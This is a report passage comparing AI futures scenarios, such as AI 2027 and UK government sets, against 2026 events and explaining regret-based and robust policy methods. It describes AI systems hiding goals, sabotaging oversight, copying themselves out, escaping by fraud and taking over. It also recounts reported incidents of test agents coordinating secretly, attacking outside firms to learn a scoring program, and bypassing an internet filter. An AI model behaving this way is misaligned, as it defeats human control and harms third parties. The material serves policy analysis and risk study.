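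Take-Off changed the most. In the older version, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one system may have become too capable for anyone to evaluate fully, but safety scored 4. In the new version, the leading AI learned during training to pursue a goal of resisting human control. It hides this goal and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. It also controls critical systems, because its developers dismissed warnings in their hurry to stay ahead of China. The office says that both of the older scenarios already covered misalignment and that the new one defines it more clearly.

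Nobody will be able to tell for some years which of the 2026 scenarios is closest, because rapid progress in 2026 and 2027 is compatible with all of them. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, while in Transformation Economy and Take-Off the decisive abilities arrive in 2029 or later.

### The story of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made claims that events could test much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already published a forecast of the years to 2026. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had run the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student working on AI hardware. Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story, which appeared on 3 April 2025.

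The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. By mid-2027, according to a summary posted with *AI 2027*, the agents have automated most of that research and progress is ten times as fast. The agents then produce Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 has its own goals and begins designing its successor to pursue those goals. OpenBrain's staff find inconclusive evidence of this, and a Chinese rival is only months behind.

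The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4's successor gains the trust of the government and the army, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read, which leads to a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. The endings are identical until late 2027, so events before then can't show which is more likely.

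Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* but described the scenario as one of many possible futures. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for a story with that much detail. The dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so even he then thought events were about as likely to come later as sooner. His median had moved by publication, and Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The title "AI 2027" still led many readers to take the year as the whole team's best guess.

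### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism of the forecasting model behind the story came from the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete, and one version assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the twentieth takes about three weeks. The infinite series adds up to 5 / 0.1, or 50 months, so AI could do tasks of any length in about four years, however short the tasks it can do today. titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the result and had too little evidence behind it.

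Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but still thought the trend would probably speed up. If AI ever matches people at tasks of every length, its task length is infinite by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a fair argument that the curve must bend upwards before such AI exists, but it doesn't show that the bend starts now or that 10% is the right figure. The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025.

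The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario's focus on AI improving itself but considers the race ending the only realistic path, objecting that the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles". Readers who agree will find no plausible way to avoid disaster in the story. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, criticise the scenario because they doubt that research inside a laboratory can speed up so much without feedback from real use.

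In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the American industry, but by early 2026 several real companies were competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. A policy of watching one leading company would suit the first scenario but would miss the danger from the two rivals in the second.

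### The authors' marks for their own work

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on track. At that pace, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, which moves the end of the scenario to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant, although the scenario depends on progress speeding up.

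The 65% combines very different results. Company revenue and valuation together scored 80%. The effect of AI on the speed of AI research scored only 17%, mostly because the graders had revised their estimate of the initial effect, as they wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. According to another reply at the AI Futures Project, their estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

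The score can depend heavily on the starting point. In an invented example, suppose forecasters estimated that AI was making research 10% faster in early 2025 and predicted 20% a year later, but the true figures were 3% and 12%. The speedup grew by 2 of the expected 10 percentage points if we measure from their original estimate, which gives a score of 20%. If we measure from the true starting figure, it grew by 9 points, and the score is 90%.

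Some of the scores had risen by the time of the reply on Second Thoughts. Revenue was further ahead of the story than at the grading, and valuation was about on track. The authors had meanwhile pushed their own dates back by two to four years, and in January 2026 they published a post to correct misunderstandings about the change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, faster than the roughly seven months METR had measured for 2019 to 2025.

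Forecasters rarely publish a score of 65% for their own work, and doing so makes the work easier to check. But these forecasters also chose what to measure, how to combine the measurements and what to assume where data was missing. Independent graders using a list of measures agreed in advance would provide better evidence.

Even if all the scenario's predictions for 2025 were correct, that wouldn't establish that its later predictions are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But some people expect the same scores as Lifland and much later dates for such AI, because they don't think benchmarks measure progress towards it very well. Their score predictions for 2025 would be as accurate as his.

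### Dated claims from a slow and a fast future

The Centre for Future Generations published its scenarios in 2025 and gave dates for many of the events in them. Plateau is its slowest scenario and Take-off its fastest, so their claims about 2025 and 2026 ought to differ the most.

| Claim | Scenario | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026 | Plateau | Held at AI companies, at least |
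| Money for huge new data centres dries up in 2026 | Plateau | Wrong |
| Progress has levelled off further by late 2026 | Plateau | Wrong so far |
| Bringing AI into complex business processes takes years | Plateau | Consistent with the evidence |
| Software agents make a major leap in February 2026 | Take-off | Largely right |
| Open Chinese models are only a few months behind | Take-off | Largely right |
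| AI doubles the pace of algorithm development by mid-2026 | Take-off | Unclear |

The evidence on spending is the clearest. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). In the Plateau scenario, by contrast, a shortage of investment is holding back larger models by late 2026, and the leading company is relying on a final, much larger training run.

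Capability has also grown faster than in Plateau. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could, half the time, complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length. The best estimate in February was 12 hours, up from about five hours for the best Claude model in METR's January table. The leap in Take-off therefore came in the right month, but the scenario's agents can also build a complete system in a single attempt, which METR's figures do not support.

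The Government Office for Science estimated that open models usually lag the best closed model by around three months, with Chinese companies leading among open-model developers.

Take-off's claim about research speed is hard to check from outside the AI companies. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithm development by mid-2026, but total innovation grows only 1.5 times because companies can't run enough experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic compiled the figure itself. Outside the AI laboratories, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September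 2026). This gap is at least similar in kind to the one in Take-off between algorithm development and total innovation.

Several of the claims that came true do little to show which scenario is more likely. Coding agents spread quickly in both Plateau and Take-off, so their success in 2026 supports each equally. Take-off has been more accurate on the claims where the two scenarios differ, which are mainly about money and the pace of progress.

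### One month, three scenarios

The Plateau scenario has matched events more closely on adoption. About one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms used it, according to the Government Office for Science. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

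The indicators for August 2026 fit three different scenarios:

- By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company gave these figures in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. They suggest Take-off.
- McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was unchanged at 37%. This fits Plateau, although the share of large firms expanding their use of agents had risen from 27% to 40%.
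- OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had paused some of their training. This is closest to Diplomacy, a third scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, in which AI incidents lead to restraint.

These indicators are consistent with each other, since a company can have excellent AI before its customers know what to do with it. But they can match different scenarios, so it is misleading to ask which one the world is "in". An economics ministry watching company earnings and a security agency watching AI research could choose opposite scenarios in the same week, each with good data.

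### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

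Later that month, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Several scenarios contained something similar.

| Scenario | Closest event | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, Centre for Future Generations | A model nearly copies itself to an outside server | 2026 | Training accidentally makes it seek power |
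| Diplomacy, Centre for Future Generations | An AI called Nova escapes to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly by fraud | Late 2027 | A user demands quick profits |
| Open Frontier, Government Office for Science | Rogue systems coordinate huge numbers of copies and evade shutdown | By 2030 | Misalignment, sabotage or failures among many agents |
| Take-Off, Government Office for Science | A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself out | From 2029 | Hidden goals learned in training |
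| "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues | Agent-4 works against its developer | Late 2027 | Goals of its own |

Diplomacy matches the cause of the real events most closely. It describes AI that, when asked to solve a hard programming problem, rewrites the test that checks the answer. METR reports a more serious case of the same fault, in which agents attacked a company to learn about a scoring program. Nova's copies also set up a shared memory, much as OpenAI's agents shared a message board. But Nova escapes through a poorly secured cloud provider after its release to millions of users, while the real failures were in the isolation of tests before release. A regulator who prepared for Nova's escape would have checked the security of cloud companies and might have overlooked how well those tests were isolated.

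Open Frontier includes large numbers of agents acting together, but it appeared in June 2026, after the first Anthropic breaches and before anyone had disclosed them. The summaries in the 2023 edition are much vaguer. Unpredictable Advanced AI includes "misuse and accidents" involving open-source models, while the models in the 2026 incidents were closed. In Plateau, major incidents are still rare in early 2026, as publicly known ones were.

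Broader groupings cover the incidents but don't help interpret them. In the Five Worlds scheme, the break-ins could fit Futurama, where human negligence causes most harm, because the tests were badly configured. They could also be an early sign of Paperclipalypse, because the agents pursued an aim nobody had given them.

### Companies that paused their own training

OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused nearly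 all work that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

None of the five British scenarios from 2026 has a developer stopping its own training. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out action by the UK government, but this doesn't rule out decisions by American companies. Augmented Growth comes closest, with dangerous incidents leading to better safety techniques and shared international standards. In Take-Off, developers dismiss the warnings and carry on.

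A company stops in only one ending of "AI 2027", and only after it finds that its best model is working against it. The real companies paused after break-ins and containment failures, without finding that a model had a long-term plan of its own.

In Diplomacy, the American president asks companies to pause new releases after Nova's escape in late 2027. Work on more capable systems also stops, then resumes after an international summit in 2028. No company calls for a halt to development until February 2029, when one can no longer make its newest model safe to release. The actual pauses came more than a year before the fictional ones and began inside the companies. The United States and China also acted earlier than in the story, where they set up a hotline for AI security after Nova's escape. The real governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, as Axios reported that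 month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

A planner who had read Diplomacy in 2025 would therefore have been ready for the right kind of trouble, but would have expected it at least a year later. She would have found no reason in the scenario to prefer it to the centre's other four, in most of which the companies keep going.

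## Planning for several scenarios at once

A government that doesn't know which AI scenario is coming can compare how its policies would do in each. It can look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, though it may be best in none. It can also start with one policy and decide in advance what would make it switch to another.

### Stress-testing a policy

Stress-testing means working out how a policy would fare in each scenario. The Government Office for Science recommends a grid with one column per scenario and four questions:

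- What would make the policy easier or harder to carry out?
- Would it look like a success or a failure in 2030, and why?
- Who would benefit, and who would lose?
- What would the government have to start, stop, change or continue doing now for the policy to work?

Suppose a health service plans to sign a ten-year contract with one American company for AI that manages appointments and patient records. The contract is invented, but the conditions in the table come from the office's 2026 scenarios.

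| Scenario | Conditions in 2030 | Likely effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI still needs occasional human help, and competition keeps it cheap | Savings are small, and the service pays an outdated price |
| Open Frontier | Freely downloadable models are good enough for most uses, and cyberattacks are frequent | The service overpays, and one successful attack could stop every clinic |
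| Augmented Growth | AI is reliable, but computing power is scarce | It works well if the company has reserved enough computing power |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate the market | It works, but the service has little bargaining power |
| Take-Off | The US government controls access to the best AI, which has hidden goals | Upgrades arrive late, and nobody can be sure the system is safe |

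The contract does well only in Augmented Growth. The health service could add a right to leave after three years, keep its records in a format that other suppliers can read, and practise running clinics without the system. These changes would cost money, and some would prove unnecessary, but they would limit the damage in the other four scenarios.

The office also suggests testing plans against shocks that the scenarios may leave out. A shock can be a surprising event, a trend that stops, or a policy that unexpectedly fails. For example, governments and AI companies might agree on safety checks that then prove inadequate because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. In another exercise, called backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

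The closest thing to a documented use on real AI policy is a case study from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care, which the Government Office for Science published with its 2026 scenarios. The department wanted to stress-test its current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health and care system would use and govern such AI. It kept three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), extended each further into the future, and then compared their effects on healthcare, social care, patients, staff and equity. Afterwards, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used their comments to refine the scenarios.

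The case study describes this method but doesn't name any policy that changed as a result, so it's unclear whether the exercise led to better decisions. The choice of scenarios is also questionable, because all three score 4 or 5 out of 5 for adoption. The department left out Slow Burn, in which public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare. A plan that relied on AI to shorten waiting lists would be especially likely to fail in that scenario, which is possible even if AI is capable, since patients or courts could resist a very good system.

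### Low-regret measures

A policy's regret in a given scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that scenario. A low-regret measure is one a government would have little reason to be sorry about, whichever scenario came true. In its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science named three low-regret areas: reducing bias in AI models, improving AI skills and awareness, and strengthening international collaboration. Its conclusions add technical safety, such as a better understanding of how models work and safeguards that are harder to get around.

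The office argues that bias, real or perceived, would discourage people from using AI in any future. It says skills would help organisations use AI safely, and a shortage of data and software engineers is one of the obstacles to using AI at all in the AI Disappoints scenario. It also says international collaboration would help because national safeguards work less well when other countries don't have them.

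These are aims rather than policies, and the office gives no costs. A one-day course on recognising fake videos and a programme to retrain a million office workers would both improve AI skills, but the retraining would cost far more. Much of that money could be wasted if AI soon took over the new jobs as well. In the 2026 Take-Off scenario, most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive work. International collaboration also depends on other governments. The office notes that slow progress could make a global agreement easier to reach but could also lead policymakers to neglect it.

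The list of low-regret measures leaves out the hardest choices. The office treats three questions as contested: how openly available powerful AI should be, how fast it should develop, and who should benefit from it. A government could carry out every measure on the list and still have to decide whether to permit powerful open models.

How much regret a policy causes also depends on whose values count. For the first set of scenarios, the office commissioned workshops with 32 members of the public, who preferred AI Disappoints to the other four futures because it avoided the dangers they feared. A finance ministry might rank the same future last, because AI barely raises productivity in it. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that everyone would score the scenarios as they do. But the group was small, and the office had deliberately made all the scenarios challenging, so the workshops don't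 show that the public wants AI to fail.

### Choosing by regret

In an invented example, a government uses these scores to choose whether to accelerate AI development, restrict it, or build resilience by paying for defences, monitoring and emergency planning. Officials score each policy from 0 to 10 in three scenarios.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Loss of control | Largest regret |
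|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 6 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Restrict | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Build resilience | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The best scores in the three scenarios are 6, 9 and 8. Building resilience falls short of them by 1, 2 and 3 points, so its largest regret is 3. Accelerating has no regret in the first two scenarios but a regret of 8 if people lose control of AI. Restricting has its largest regret, 6, if progress continues safely. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will therefore build resilience, although that policy isn't the best in any scenario.

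This rule doesn't require probabilities. If the government is willing to estimate them, it can compare expected scores instead. Let *p* be the probability of loss of control, and suppose the other two scenarios share the rest equally. The expected scores are then:

- 7.5 × (1 − *p*) for accelerating
- 2.5 + 5.5*p* for restricting
- 6 − *p* for building resilience

Building resilience has the highest expected score when *p* is between about 23% and 54%. Accelerating scores highest below that range, and restricting scores highest above it. Two ministers who put the probability of loss of control at 25% and 50% disagree a great deal about AI, but based on these scores they should choose the same policy.

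The choice of scenarios can matter more than the disagreement between the two rules. If the government removes loss of control from the set, accelerating is best in both remaining scenarios, so it wins under either rule. Whoever excludes loss of control as too speculative therefore in effect chooses the policy, even though no scores have changed and nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Weighting every scenario equally can also change which policy is chosen. With the three scenarios above, building resilience has an expected score of about 5.7 and accelerating has 5. The UK's 2026 set has two scenarios with slow progress, two with continued progress and one with take-off. If the invented set were structured the same way, with its first two scenarios each appearing twice, loss of control would get only 20% of the weight. Accelerating would then score higher, at 6 against 5.8. Duplicating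 scenarios wouldn't change the largest regrets.

Choosing by largest regret also has a weakness, because it ignores how likely each scenario is. A scenario with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with a 50% chance, so adding a far-fetched disaster can change the result.

Expected scores are sensitive to the score given to the worst outcome. The example gives accelerating a score of 0 in the loss of control scenario, only 6 points below its score in the slow progress scenario. If that 0 were −100, to reflect the possibility of extinction, building resilience would have a higher expected score than accelerating whenever loss of control was more than about 1.4% likely.

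### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Three scenarios are few enough to score by hand, but they leave out most of what could happen. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed robust decision making, which uses a computer to test plans in hundreds to millions of futures. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the important factors affect one another, how likely different values of those factors are, or which outcomes are desirable. People debating AI disagree about all three.

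The method works roughly as follows:

1. The analysts list the actions the government could take, the uncertain factors it can't control, and the measures people would use to judge the results.
2. They write a computer model of how the actions and uncertain factors could produce those results.
3. The computer runs each plan with many different combinations of assumptions.
4. The analysts look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, by the standards of people with different values.
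5. The computer searches for futures in which that plan does badly.
6. The analysts improve the plan and test it again.

For an AI policy, the actions might include licensing and safety research. The uncertain factors might include how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control, and the measures might include incomes, deaths and the concentration of power. Analysts can leave probabilities until the end. Once they know in which futures a plan fails, they can ask how likely those futures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice. The 23% and 54% in the invented example are thresholds of this kind.

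Analysts can also use the failures to define scenarios. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described this technique, called scenario discovery, in a 2010 article. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting scenarios as sets of future conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. A computer runs the policy through thousands of simulated futures, then searches for a simple description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.

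Suppose a plan to allow powerful open models fails in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures. The computer finds that 1,800 futures have two things in common: open models are less than six months behind the best closed ones, and laboratories don't screen orders for synthetic DNA. The plan fails in 1,500 of these 1,800. These two conditions cover 75% of all the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that meet them. Analysts could call this scenario "close behind, no screening". It also suggests improving the plan by requiring screening before allowing the models.

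The British and European teams worked in the opposite order, deciding which futures mattered before anyone had a particular policy to test. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. A ban on open models would do the most unnecessary harm in those futures. Scenario discovery applied to such a ban could identify them as a scenario, provided the simulation included them.

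Lempert (2020) lists weaknesses of scenarios chosen by experts, including bias, inconsistency and a lack of connection to the decision at hand. In *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016) found that most climate and energy studies that use a handful of scenarios capture only part of the uncertainty about the future.

Choosing scenarios in advance, though, lets departments discuss the same futures. Scenario discovery produces a different set for every policy, so a health ministry and a defence ministry would have no common set. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to be a shared baseline for the whole government. Departments could compare plans against these scenarios, then run their own simulations to find failures that the scenarios don't include.

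The main obstacle to using these methods for AI is the lack of a reliable model. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied robust decision making to a well-defined military problem. It tested ways of choosing a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust in a wide range of futures. Planners can estimate how many missiles a campaign would need, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how a licensing law would affect the chance that AI escapes control. Every run of a simulation could therefore rest on the same wrong assumption.

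Some writers propose using simulation for AI policy anyway. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the subject is too complex for traditional scenario planning to find policies that are robust in all respects. It cites the founding of OpenAI, which badly surprised people who worried about AI risk, as the kind of event organisations should be better prepared for.

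Using several models can partly make up for the lack of an agreed one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends model pluralism, along with methods that involve the public and decision makers in the analysis. A government could test the same law in a model where AI quickly automates its own research, as in "AI 2027", and in another where organisations take decades to adopt AI. If the law did well in both, the government wouldn't need to decide which model was right.

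### Signposts and plans that change

A plan can be more robust if it changes as people learn more. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues tested their method on the problem of making economic growth environmentally sustainable over the twenty-first century. They compared fixed strategies ranging from staying the course to a crash effort and found none robust. A "safety valve" strategy, which could relax its environmental target, did better, though they still found futures in which it performed badly. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) explain that a safety valve ensures emissions fall without letting the cost get too high.

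A safety valve that relaxes the rules when they become expensive might be dangerous in AI policy. Emissions do their damage gradually, so a government that loosens its emissions target can tighten it again later. If a government loosened its AI testing rules and a system then escaped control, the government might not get a chance to correct the mistake. AI plans may therefore need triggers that tighten the rules as well as triggers that loosen them.

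An adaptive plan needs signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance to indicate which scenario is unfolding. The Government Office for Science asks departments how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure. Its scenarios include some possible signposts, such as how far open models lag the best closed ones. The lag is about 18 months in Transformation Economy but small in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, major developers stop releasing open models altogether. The office estimated the real lag at around three months in 2026, so a large increase would be evidence against Open Frontier.

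A signpost is useful only if it leads to a decision in time, and a general promise to "monitor developments" gives nobody a reason to act. The health service in the earlier example could instead agree to look for another supplier if open models fell nine months behind, since it might then become too dependent on a few American companies. If finding a supplier took 18 months, the search would have to start well before those companies could dictate their terms.

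The UK's 2026 scenarios diverge on AI capability so late that an official who waits for a clear sign of which one is unfolding might have only a year or two left before 2030.

The worst scenario may give no clear signal. In Take-Off, the AI conceals its goals, the incidents look isolated, and each repair seems to work. If a plan tightens the rules only when evaluators find clear evidence of hidden goals, the rules would stay the same. The plan could instead require developers to show that a system is safe before giving it control of critical services, so that a lack of evidence would lead to caution.

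### The argument for resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known argument for building resilience. They consider what governments should do when experts disagree so deeply, and they don't think anyone has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They therefore distrust policies that depend on such estimates. Instead, they want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and transparency, and to prepare society to cope with many kinds of shocks.

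Some recommended measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early-warning systems, reporting rules for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software. Similarly, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack without having predicted whether a criminal or a rogue AI would launch it.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations. They expect such limits to be hard to enforce and to create single points of failure. If every hospital and bank used one of two approved models, a flaw in one model could affect many of them at once. They prefer competition, several regulators and wide access to AI, including open models.

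This part of their proposal works better in some scenarios than others. They acknowledge that restricting access might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power if AI is a normal technology. They also acknowledge that open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could release a dangerous superintelligence. "Build resilience" can therefore refer to two different policies. Backups and incident reports are useful in almost every scenario, but support for open models is partly a bet that loss of control won't happen.

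### Where hedging fails

Some policies can't be combined. The dominance doctrine recommends that a country race to build superintelligence, while the extinction doctrine recommends that it stop. A compromise wouldn't satisfy supporters of either doctrine and could be worse than either policy. For example, a country that slowed its own developers slightly might lose its lead without making AI any safer.

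Governments can still prepare for both a race and a pause before choosing between them. Secure data centres would keep rivals from stealing a country's models, which would help it win a race, and would also make a pause easier to enforce. Inspectors who could verify how much computing power a company used would make an international agreement possible without committing anyone to it. Delaying the choice has drawbacks, though, and can't go on for ever. If one side is already close to superintelligence, continuing to prepare in effect lets the race go on.

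Another objection is that a moderate policy may do almost nothing in the worst case. In the invented example, building resilience scores 5 if people lose control of AI, which could be far too high. Backups and emergency plans might not stop a system that outplans everyone trying to restrain it. If the score were 1, the policy's largest regret would rise from 3 to 7, and restricting, whose largest regret is 6, would become the better choice. Building resilience would also never have the highest expected score, whatever the probability of loss of control, as long as the other two scenarios remained equally likely. Someone who believes the extinction doctrine therefore has good reason to reject building resilience, even if it looks balanced.

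Supporters of resilience can reply that it might still stop weaker systems early enough to prevent a worse disaster. This is plausible for gradual failures, such as a group of agents that escapes and can't yet resist shutdown, but much less convincing for a sudden takeover. The stress test should therefore score the two separately instead of giving "loss of control" a single number.

A third problem is that extra work may make the biggest difference in a future that isn't the most likely one. Suppose a charity gives a 20% chance to dangerous AI arriving before 2030 and an 80% chance to it arriving later. It thinks that a grant to prepare for early arrival would prevent 3 units of harm if AI did come early, because few other people are ready for that, and that a grant to prepare for later arrival would prevent only half a unit if it came later, because many others will be working on the problem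 by then. The expected benefits are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units for the first grant and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units for the second. On these figures, the charity should fund the first grant, even though early arrival is less likely.

The result depends heavily on guesses about how much harm each grant would prevent. More time could make a grant more valuable, since new researchers could finish their training and legislators could correct bad laws. If the later grant prevented 1 unit of harm instead of half a unit, its expected benefit would be 0.8, and the charity should make the opposite choice. Returns also tend to diminish as more people work on the same problem, so a small charity might reasonably specialise in one future even if a whole government shouldn't.

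Governments also differ in how much they can influence AI's development. The Government Office for Science notes that British policymakers can only partly affect global factors such as AI capability and market structure. Britain can do more to protect its own hospitals than to change the pace of American research, so domestic preparations deserve a larger share of its effort than they might in the United States.

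Governments face a similar choice when experts' forecasts differ by decades, as those in "AI 2027" and those of Narayanan and Kapoor do. In its 2026 guidance, the Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to focus too much on when AGI will arrive, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before then. A plan organised around a single year would also need rewriting whenever the forecast changed.

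Planners can also compare measures by how long they take to become useful. Incident reporting might start within months, while a programme to train safety researchers might take six years. If there is a 30% chance that decisive AI arrives before the researchers are ready, and their training is worthless in that case, the programme's expected value is still 70% of what it would be if they were certain to be ready in time. That could easily justify its cost, but the programme wouldn't protect anyone if AI arrived first. A government that takes both early and late dates seriously therefore needs some measures that work within a year, even if the slow ones have a higher expected value.
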